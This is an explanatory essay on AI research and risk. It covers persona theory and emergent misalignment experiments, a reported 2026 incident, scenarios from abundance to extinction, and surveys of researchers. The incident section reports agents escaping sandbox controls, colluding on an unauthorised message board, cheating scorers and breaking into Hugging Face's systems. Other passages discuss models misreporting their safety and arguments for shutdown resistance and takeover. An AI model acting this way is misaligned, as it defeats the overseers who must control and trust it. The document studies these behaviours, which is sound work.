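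Other behaviour looks less human. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose goals differently from people when directing their own learning, and that telling the models to act as human participants had little effect. Marks and colleagues explain odd behaviour in general as a model's failure to portray a realistic character well. Similarly, an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, however realistic they are meant to be. This explanation works well for arithmetic mistakes, but applying it to every failure to act like a human would make the theory impossible to test.

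A better test is what a model writes when it is not speaking as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would have to solve a probability problem, and if tails, write a program for poisoning a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model, not yet trained as an assistant, usually gave heads and tails about equal chances.

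The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words that were not the Assistant's. A hidden agent behind the character might have caused this, but training may also have spread the Assistant's traits to everything the model writes. Other results count against a hidden agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file, as a base model would. It did not write a poem or pursue any other visible aim.

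### How a narrow lesson can produce a villain

The best evidence that training works through characters comes from a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they trained a well-behaved language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

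The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance. Most of the answers were still acceptable. Another AI model judged each answer for both alignment and coherence, so that incoherent answers would not be counted as misaligned.

The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a course on computer security. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully, as praise for real bullying would. A different sort of person would write the code in each case. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program without being asked is probably malicious, and a malicious person is more likely to praise a dictator.

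Nadaf also looked inside a model for signs of a harmful character. The model processed the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal numbers reflected who seemed to be speaking. Much the same difference appeared in four unrelated subjects, and it was present before any harmful training. When Nadaf removed this reckless pattern throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to a model that had not received the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

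These numbers are striking, but they come from one fairly small model. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the method may have worked partly by preventing that learning. Nadaf found the pattern after the model had been trained as an assistant, so the pattern may not have come from ordinary text. Code presented as teaching material also produced at least as many misaligned answers in this model as the plain insecure code did, so Betley and colleagues' most telling comparison did not hold up there.

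A model can become misaligned without being trained on harmful content. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained a model on false answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and more than 60% of the time after training on the most absurdly wrong mathematics. It kept giving wrong answers when it wrote freely, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability.

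The researchers then changed single facts from recent news. For one set of training examples, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For another, they described to the model a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. For 11 of the 12 facts, the model trained on answers from the imagined world became less misaligned than the model trained on the bare assertions.

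A theory about characters can explain the direction of this result, because someone who repeats what he knows to be false is a liar, while someone who has been misinformed may be honest. It explains the size of the result less well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly each set of examples suggested traits such as dishonesty, and the two sets scored about the same, although one did more damage. Either the measurements are too crude or the character is only part of the explanation.

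### Whether the villain is a consistent character

If harmful training replaces a good character with a bad one, the bad one should be recognisable from one task to the next. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad material, then asked each copy which of two descriptions it resembled, one of a well-behaved AI system and one of a badly behaved one.

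The copies trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the bad description at least 96% of the time. The copies trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the good description every time, even though the legal and security copies gave some of the most harmful answers. When the copy trained on insecure code was shown one of its own harmful answers next to an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely only 14% of the time.

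Many human villains think well of themselves, and a malicious character might also lie about being malicious. The persona selection model is therefore consistent with both kinds of copy, but it did not predict which training material would produce each kind. Half of these copies would have given the wrong answer to a company that asked them whether they were safe.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters at all. They trained four models on insecure code, and their average alignment scores fell from around 90 out of 100 to between 42 and 68. Each model also answered a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% before the training to 73% afterwards, compared with 48% after similar training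 on secure code.

The models also became less consistent. When playing the same character, they gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, although they did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. Most of this inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, so it is weaker evidence of an effect specific to models that became malicious. But if training had only replaced the Assistant with a malicious character, the model should have been able to play a nurse or a farmer as well as it did before.

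The results of these studies can all be explained without a hidden agent. They add to the theory of characters by showing that the characters can be inconsistent or badly played, and that even when we can use the theory to predict roughly what a model will become, we may not be able to predict how bad it will be.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack of July 2026 involved far more capable systems. OpenAI was testing several models on computer security tasks when their agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, that the models were working under reduced safeguards, and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals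 of their assigned tasks".

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to find out what goals the agents had been pursuing. They published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

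The agents seem to have wanted a good score. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

People cheat in exams too, but they usually want the grade for something else, like a job or their parents' approval. The agents went to far greater lengths for a score that, as far as anyone has reported, was of no further use to them. But they talked about it in very human terms. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that they justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the good of the "collective".

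Pachocki says that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people into helping them but ignored other limits that followed from the values OpenAI had taught them, which he takes as a failure to generalise. This is also odd by human standards, because a person who thought it wrong to trick an employee would normally see that it was wrong to break into the employer's computers. But people can also keep some moral limits while ignoring others, as burglars do who would never threaten anyone.

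The agents' training may explain much of their behaviour. OpenAI told CyberScoop, a computer security news site, that the behaviour had first appeared in its research systems in May, more than two months earlier. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company's technical report found that OpenAI had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. If so, the agents were repeating, on a larger scale, behaviour that had earned them rewards. That would explain why they started without assuming a villainous character or an alien goal, and the responsibility lies with the people who set the rewards.

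Both accounts can explain why they went so far. Training a model to cheat could turn its Assistant into the kind of character who cheats, and who talks about collectives and sacrifice because fictional characters do. Or enough training could create a drive for reward that isn't part of any character. The online forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* takes the second view. It accepts that a little reinforcement learning may work by selecting characters, but argues that a lot of it favours whatever strategy earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would adopt it. Another forum post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, calls the theory of personas incomplete even for today's systems.

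Some supporters of the theory accept part of this. The writer Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Owain Evans, who studies emergent misalignment, thinks most sophisticated behaviour in these models comes from personas rather than a hidden alien agent. He makes a possible exception for cheating to earn rewards, which may come from a motive that never became part of the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, writing five months before the attack, were unsure whether their theory would fit less well as developers added more training of this kind, but had not seen the fit worsen during 2025.

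Pachocki describes how the two accounts could both be partly right. A model may start out with thoughts that look well aligned. If developers then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. Its reasoning would then show a familiar kind of self-deception, produced by stronger pressure to score well than any person has faced.

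### How much conduct can tell us

A system that has learned to predict human writing will produce writing that looks human, whatever is going on inside it. A model could talk of sacrifice because it is playing a loyal comrade, or because it has learned that such talk gets other agents to cooperate. Some assistants can even distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models, but *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that they are recognising the style of the Assistant character, so the ability reveals little about any self beyond that character.

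Mathematical proofs written by AI are similarly weak evidence of how human a model's reasoning is. A proof has to persuade a reader step by step, and mathematicians normally leave out their false starts and hunches, so readers can learn little from a finished proof about how anyone found it. A model could reach a theorem by a route no human would take and still write the proof in the style of a textbook, so its scratch work would be better evidence than the proof.

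An AI system's behavior is better evidence when the two accounts predict different behavior, as they might in the coin test, or when researchers can change something inside the model and observe the effect, as Nadaf did. Hardly any reports from ordinary use meet either condition. Nobody controlled the conditions at Hugging Face, and the investigators had only six days.

Reported incidents are also a biased sample of what AI systems do, and nobody knows whether they make the systems look better or worse overall. Routine successes, such as an agent sorting invoices correctly, don't make the news, and researchers deliberately created the misaligned models in the emergent misalignment experiments to study them. This makes AI systems look worse than they usually are. But failures can also go unnoticed, which makes the systems look better. According to Semafor, later generations of agents continued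 the July attackers' work undetected for weeks. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on good data hid a model's misalignment from general tests but left it in place for requests that resembled the original bad examples.

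## Scenarios for humanity, from paradise to extinction

We can't learn much about the long-term future from how today's AI systems behave, so people write scenarios to think about it. A scenario is a chain of events in which each step is supposed to make the next one possible. If every step is possible given the ones before it, the scenario shows that the outcome could come about in that way.

A detailed scenario doesn't show how likely its outcome is. Detail makes a scenario more convincing, but every added detail is one more thing that might not happen. A scenario with five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has a 33% chance of coming true. The outcome may be more likely than the scenario, because other events can also lead to it.

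### Abundance, and what people would do with it

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could achieve in five to ten years.

Amodei's answer depends on what else the geniuses would need. Extra intelligence doesn't help someone who is waiting for cells to grow, just as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He also lists other limits, including missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, human laws and habits, and physics.

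He thinks a lack of ingenuity is the main limit on progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or watch living cells, accounts for more than half of that progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He doubts it could fit a century into one year, because many experiments can't start until earlier ones produce results.

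Clinical trials would slow this down less than we might expect. Amodei argues that trials are long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

The results might include an end to most cancers and most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei is less sure about anything that depends on politics. He hopes poor countries' economies could grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would reach only about $5,000 in five years, but about $12,400, close to China's, in ten. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, so he wants democracies to get ahead in AI and offer its benefits to countries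 that support them. He also admits he doesn't know how people would earn a living once AI could do everything more cheaply.

This scenario needs a mind with abilities far beyond ours and goals that fit ours. Amodei assumes the goals. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and that with any other kind the discussion returns to risks. His essay therefore describes what we might gain from solving alignment, but gives no reason to think we will.

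His later essays deal more with that gap. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) still opposed a complete stop, but called for legal speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over AI development.

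Amodei claims that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern the technology, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make the danger very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection seems fair. Our choices surely affect the risk, but it doesn't follow that any choice now open to us would make it small.

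Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if everything went right and they lived in a "solved world", where technology has advanced about as far as it can and people govern themselves well. They would not need to work, and they would also lose many of their reasons for doing things in their free time. There would be little point in going to the gym if a pill made you just as fit, or in practising the piano if a machine could put the skill straight into your brain.

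Amodei thinks people would manage. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and he doesn't mind that someone else is much better at it. But he still has to train, whereas a cyclist in Bostrom's world could ask for stronger legs. Bostrom replies that pleasure and beauty don't have to be useful, and that people could set themselves goals as they do in games. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but chooses to use a club. Some goals, such as keeping a promise to a friend, would also still depend on other people.

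A goal that we invent and can drop may feel less serious than one that hunger or illness forces on us. Bostrom considers whether people might alter their own brains to care about invented goals. People who altered their brains enough would themselves have radically different minds.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a less dramatic future than paradise or extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI could eventually matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades to spread. They separate progress in AI research from the slower work of turning it into useful products, persuading people to adopt them and reorganising workplaces around them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to replace one central engine with many small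 motors and rearrange the building.

They also doubt that intelligence alone brings power. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, and that AI adds to those tools. More and more jobs would consist of directing and checking AI systems. For a machine to destroy the world by taking an order too literally, someone would first have to trust it with great power, and a machine that literal would probably have failed at much smaller tasks long before. In this scenario, AI systems could think in very strange ways, as long as people kept control of what the systems could do.

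Amodei's list of limits on intelligence is much like theirs, but they disagree about how quickly AI could get around those limits, for example by finding ways to replace months of animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish.

Slow adoption offers little protection from a system that causes harm before anyone adopts it. For example, OpenAI had not yet released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. AI could also speed up AI research without spreading beyond the companies that build it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary security measures, such as giving a program only the access it needs, would limit the damage. They could also be right that hospitals, courts and the wider economy will change slowly, but their account may still be a poor guide to accidents in laboratories.

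### Machines as our descendants

Some people would welcome humanity's replacement by machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that the culture we pass on now matters more than our genes, and that intelligent robots would inherit it. They would work for us at first, then outgrow us and go their own way while humanity gradually faded out. Moravec saw this as parents giving way to their children.

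Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued in talks and interviews since 2023 that such a succession is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority runs the world, so none could prevent it. He also expects researchers to eventually discover how intelligence works and to continue once machines match people. Over time, he argues, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He thinks we should prepare for this and regard the machines as our offspring.

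The last step of Sutton's argument often fails among people, since the cleverest person in a country seldom governs it. Sutton can point instead to the gap between humans and other animals, which is a better comparison for a machine far more intelligent than us. But showing that something will happen doesn't show that it is good. Most people who accept that they will die, for example, still want to put it off.

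The comparison with children is also strained, because parents usually choose to have children, and nobody has to die early to make room for them. Moravec's slow retirement would avoid early deaths only if the machines were willing to wait. The machines might also feel nothing. Bostrom has described a future with technological marvels but no conscious beings to enjoy them as a Disneyland without children. A worthy successor would need experiences and goals worth having, as well as great abilities.

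### People who are safe but powerless

In several of the twelve futures that the physicist Max Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* (2017), people survive but no longer run the world. A "benevolent dictator" AI enforces strict rules, abolishes poverty and disease, and divides the Earth into sectors where people can choose between ways of life. A "protector god" AI stays hidden and helps people in small ways, so that they still feel in control and many doubt that it exists. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, much as we keep animals, and they are unhappy.

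These futures require a system that can overpower humanity and that either cares a little about people or finds them interesting. Feeding everyone on Earth would take a very small share of the resources it controlled. Its goals need not be very strange, since humans also run zoos and dictatorships.

Many people would not call life under the benevolent dictator a disaster. People living under it would be healthier and richer than almost anyone today, and most of us already have little influence over our governments. But its subjects could not vote the AI system out or outlive it, as people can with a human government. If its idea of a good life was slightly wrong, or changed over the centuries, nobody could correct it. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential lies in governing itself.

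Tegmark also describes the reverse, an "enslaved god", in which people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce whatever they want. This could lead to abundance or tyranny, depending on who gives the orders.

### Losing control without a revolt

People could also become powerless without any machine seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, the people in charge have less reason to care when citizens protest or workers strike.

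Losses in one area make losses elsewhere more likely. Companies that rely on AI earn more and can spend more on lobbying, and the laws they obtain may make it even easier to replace people. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, it influences what the public thinks about these changes. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back on AI may fall behind its rivals.

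Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can pay for an army without taxing many people and often give their citizens little say in government. In the worst case, people would eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter. This could happen without AI systems having strange goals or deceiving anyone, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

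That makes it hard to see why the owners would let it happen. Loyal AI advisers could warn them, and people with shares in AI companies could live on the profits, as many pensioners live on investments now. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a warning helps only people who can act on it. Shares are worth something only while courts enforce the owners' rights, and votes matter only while officials respect the result. This explains how people could be unable to recover power they had lost. It is less clear why they would give up so much in the first place, although voters and governments have often failed to deal with slow problems they could see coming.

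### Extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence would lead to human extinction, partly because developers can't choose exactly what a system ends up wanting. Evolution favoured ancestors of ours who liked energy-rich food, yet we now enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might want things that only distantly resemble what its training rewarded.

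An AI whose aims conflicted with ours would have little use for humans, but it could use the Earth's matter and energy. It would also have a reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win. People might then die as a side effect of whatever it was building. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about how this could happen, in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and later releases an engineered disease. They don't offer the details as a prediction. They say you can be confident that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will play.

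Chess programs have beaten people many times, but no AI system has ever overthrown humanity. Critics complain that the argument rests too much on analogies, such as the one with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter, because a system that can't yet win has good reason to behave well, and we would get only one attempt with a system that can. The two situations do differ, but if good behaviour can never count against their theory, the theory is very hard to test, and we should be less confident in it than they are.

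### Why different goals might lead to the same conduct

The extinction scenario usually relies on instrumental convergence to explain why a system with unknown goals would turn against us. This is the claim that certain things are useful for reaching almost any final goal. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Steve Omohundro reached this idea in 2008 from economic theory. He argued that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, gain resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody had programmed it to do so. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards.

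Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the argument for catastrophe needs two more premises. The first is that developers cannot make sure, before they release a system, that they have trained out the tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman system that sought power would be catastrophic for us.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence combines, that power is useful for most goals and that most agents will pursue it. The first could be true without the second. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the amount of power matters. Most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. But people have reasons to hold back that a superintelligence might lack.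 Bank robbers often get caught, and most people care about those they would hurt.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the basic claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires, and asked which choices would become more likely simply because she was rational. He found that she would be biased towards choices that left less to chance, choices that preserved her desires, and choices that gave her more options later.

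A small example shows why she would favour certainty. Suppose Sia gives every outcome a random score between 0 and 1 and has to pick one of three acts. One act has a guaranteed outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two outcomes. She will pick the guaranteed outcome about 38% of the time and each coin toss about 31%. A coin toss is worth the average of two scores, which tends to be middling, while a single score is more often very high or very low. The very low scores don't reduce her preference for certainty much, because she can choose another act.

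Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where she can choose any of nine. Her favourite of the ten will be behind the second door nine times out of ten. For an AI system, being switched off looks like the first door and staying on like the second, which is one reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

But staying on usually also leaves more to chance. The two biases can then favor opposite choices, and Gallow told a critic that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. He concluded that we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, her intelligence or her resources.

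Gallow's conclusion depends on how he picks Sia's desires. In his model, we can't infer anything about how much she likes one possible world from how much she likes another. Real goals are rarely like that. An agent that likes a world with a trillion paperclips will probably like a world with two trillion even more, and more steel will nearly always be useful to it. Gallow asked critics of his method what other probability distribution over desires he should use. Any answer is a claim about what goals AI systems are likely to have. If training tends to produce goals that a system can always pursue further, resources will be useful to most systems.

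Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know something about its goals. For instance, one option might guarantee a choice between a few outcomes, while another might give a small chance to choose between many. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was.

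Whether an agent would try to take over the world depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose success would bring the agent's favourite outcome, with a score of 1, failure would score 0, and the chance of success is 90%. If the only alternative is a single outcome with a random score between 0 and 1, the agent will attempt a takeover 90% of the time. If it can instead live peacefully and choose the best of ten such outcomes, it will attempt a takeover only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance of success, that figure rises to 90%. An agent that could get much of what it wanted by cooperating would therefore have less reason to fight, but this would protect us less as its chance of winning rose.

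Philosophers have also questioned whether a rational agent would protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any of its goals, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of them. This argument works well for an agent whose goals drift without warning, but it is less convincing for one that learns on Monday that its developers will retrain it on Tuesday, since it would judge the change by the goal it has on Monday.

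Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects on more practical grounds that the usual argument assumes a system that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He thinks it more likely that training mostly selects a humanlike persona. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, rather than leaving it to find its own means. He still takes extinction seriously, because AI systems develop many strange behaviours, and some could be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game where it must eliminate all the other players, and most of these ideas could also occur to a disturbed person.

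The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued an instrumental goal when they broke into the company's systems to learn how to get a better score. But nobody has reported that they tried to gain lasting power. The attack is therefore good evidence that AI systems will take forbidden routes to a narrow goal, and much weaker evidence that they will try to take over the world.

### Futures with vast suffering

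A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. Researchers such as David Althaus, Lukas Gloor and Brian Tomasik use the term "s-risks" for the danger of far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) describes several ways that suffering could occur on a vast scale. An economy might depend on enormous numbers of digital workers capable of suffering, much as farmers now keep billions of animals in bad conditions without wishing them any harm. A powerful agent might also cause suffering deliberately, out of hatred or to carry out a threat. Or people might spread wild animals to other planets, where they would face the same hunger and disease as on Earth.

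A system with nearly the right goals could be worse in this respect than a wholly strange one. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep people alive in misery, but one that had learned a distorted version of caring for people might do so. Tomasik calls this a "near miss". Something similar happened on a tiny scale in 2019, when a bug in OpenAI's code reversed the reward while researchers were training a language model on human preferences. The model learned to produce the text that people rated worst, which was sexually explicit. The researchers didn't notice until training had finished because they were asleep.

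Hardly anyone wants vast suffering, and advanced technology might make it unnecessary. Meat grown from cells could replace factory farms, for instance, and programs without feelings could do the work of programs that suffer. But people have long been able to treat farm animals better, and have often chosen cheaper meat instead.

These scenarios depend on conscious experience more than the others. If Seth is right that digital computers can't be conscious, digital workers couldn't suffer, although people and animals still could.

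### Strange minds and dangerous minds

These outcomes require quite different things of the minds involved:

| Outcome | What it requires | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI that is far abler than us and has goals that fit ours, and benefits that reach most people | Amodei; Bostrom on life afterwards |
| Gradual change | Slow adoption, and people who keep control of what AI can do | Narayanan and Kapoor |
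| Worthy successors | Machines that outgrow us and have experiences and values worth having | Moravec, Sutton |
| Safe but powerless people | An AI system that controls the world and wants to keep people alive | Tegmark, as a possibility |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer need people, and people who react too late | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Extinction | AI with goals that conflict with our survival and enough power to achieve them | Yudkowsky and Soares |
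| Vast suffering | Many minds that can suffer, and a powerful agent that is indifferent or cruel | Althaus and Gloor, Tomasik, Baumann, as a warning |

A radically different mind isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can before midnight on one particular computer. No human lives by such a goal, but controlling the world would help the system very little, and after midnight it would have no goal left.

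A catastrophe doesn't require a radically different mind either. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires only cheap and obedient AI, and some of the characters that worry Amodei come from human fiction. He also asks us to imagine his country of geniuses as mercenaries who follow any order, in which case the motives behind a catastrophe would be entirely human. Terrorists could use them to kill on a huge scale, and a dictator could use them to take over the world.

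## Surveys and forecasts of very good and very bad outcomes

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters how likely paradise or extinction is. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### What AI researchers have said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which was sent in 2023 to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. One question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

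The mean probability for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, and the median (the middle answer when the answers are put in order) was 5%. In 2016, the median was also 5%, and the median for extremely good outcomes was 20%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Many researchers who lean optimistic or pessimistic still see some chance of the opposite extreme. In a 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

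Many respondents also expected AI systems to behave strangely. Grace and colleagues asked whether at least some of the best systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% that some would often surprise people. Taking action to gain power, which most extinction scenarios depend on, was the only trait the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

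AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of those invited replied. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", respondents gave a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. In 2023, the mean answer to the same question was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

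The median doubled, but opinion may have changed much less. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2024, 51% did so across all the wordings combined.

These researchers answered the survey a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. When AI Impacts asked them what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster than the current speed and 34% chose slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so we can't tell from them how far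 opinion has moved.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts gave three versions of its extinction question to different groups, chosen at random:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
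| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so the probability in the second row should not be higher than in the first. But the second row's median is twice as high, and the means of groups this size would rarely differ so much by chance. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, just as added detail makes a scenario more convincing.

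The format of the question mattered more. Nearly everyone who answered one of these three questions also divided 100% among the five outcomes, where the mean for extremely bad ones was only 9%. The two kinds of question describe similar but not identical outcomes. People may give less to the worst outcome when they have to leave room for four others.

Researchers' predictions about automation show a similar problem. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

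People with less training in probability can be far less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Some answers were nearly a million times smaller than others. People gave the smaller answers when the question included examples of the odds of rare events, which may have reminded them how low a probability can be.

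Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the surveys are because they misunderstand the method. The 2023 results give her some support, since the medians for all four questions about the worst outcomes were 5% or 10%. But all four asked for a percentage without giving examples of small odds, so the similar medians don't show that the effect Karger found wouldn't occur among researchers.

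Portfolio mentions another study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with high estimates of the risk, because someone might think that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

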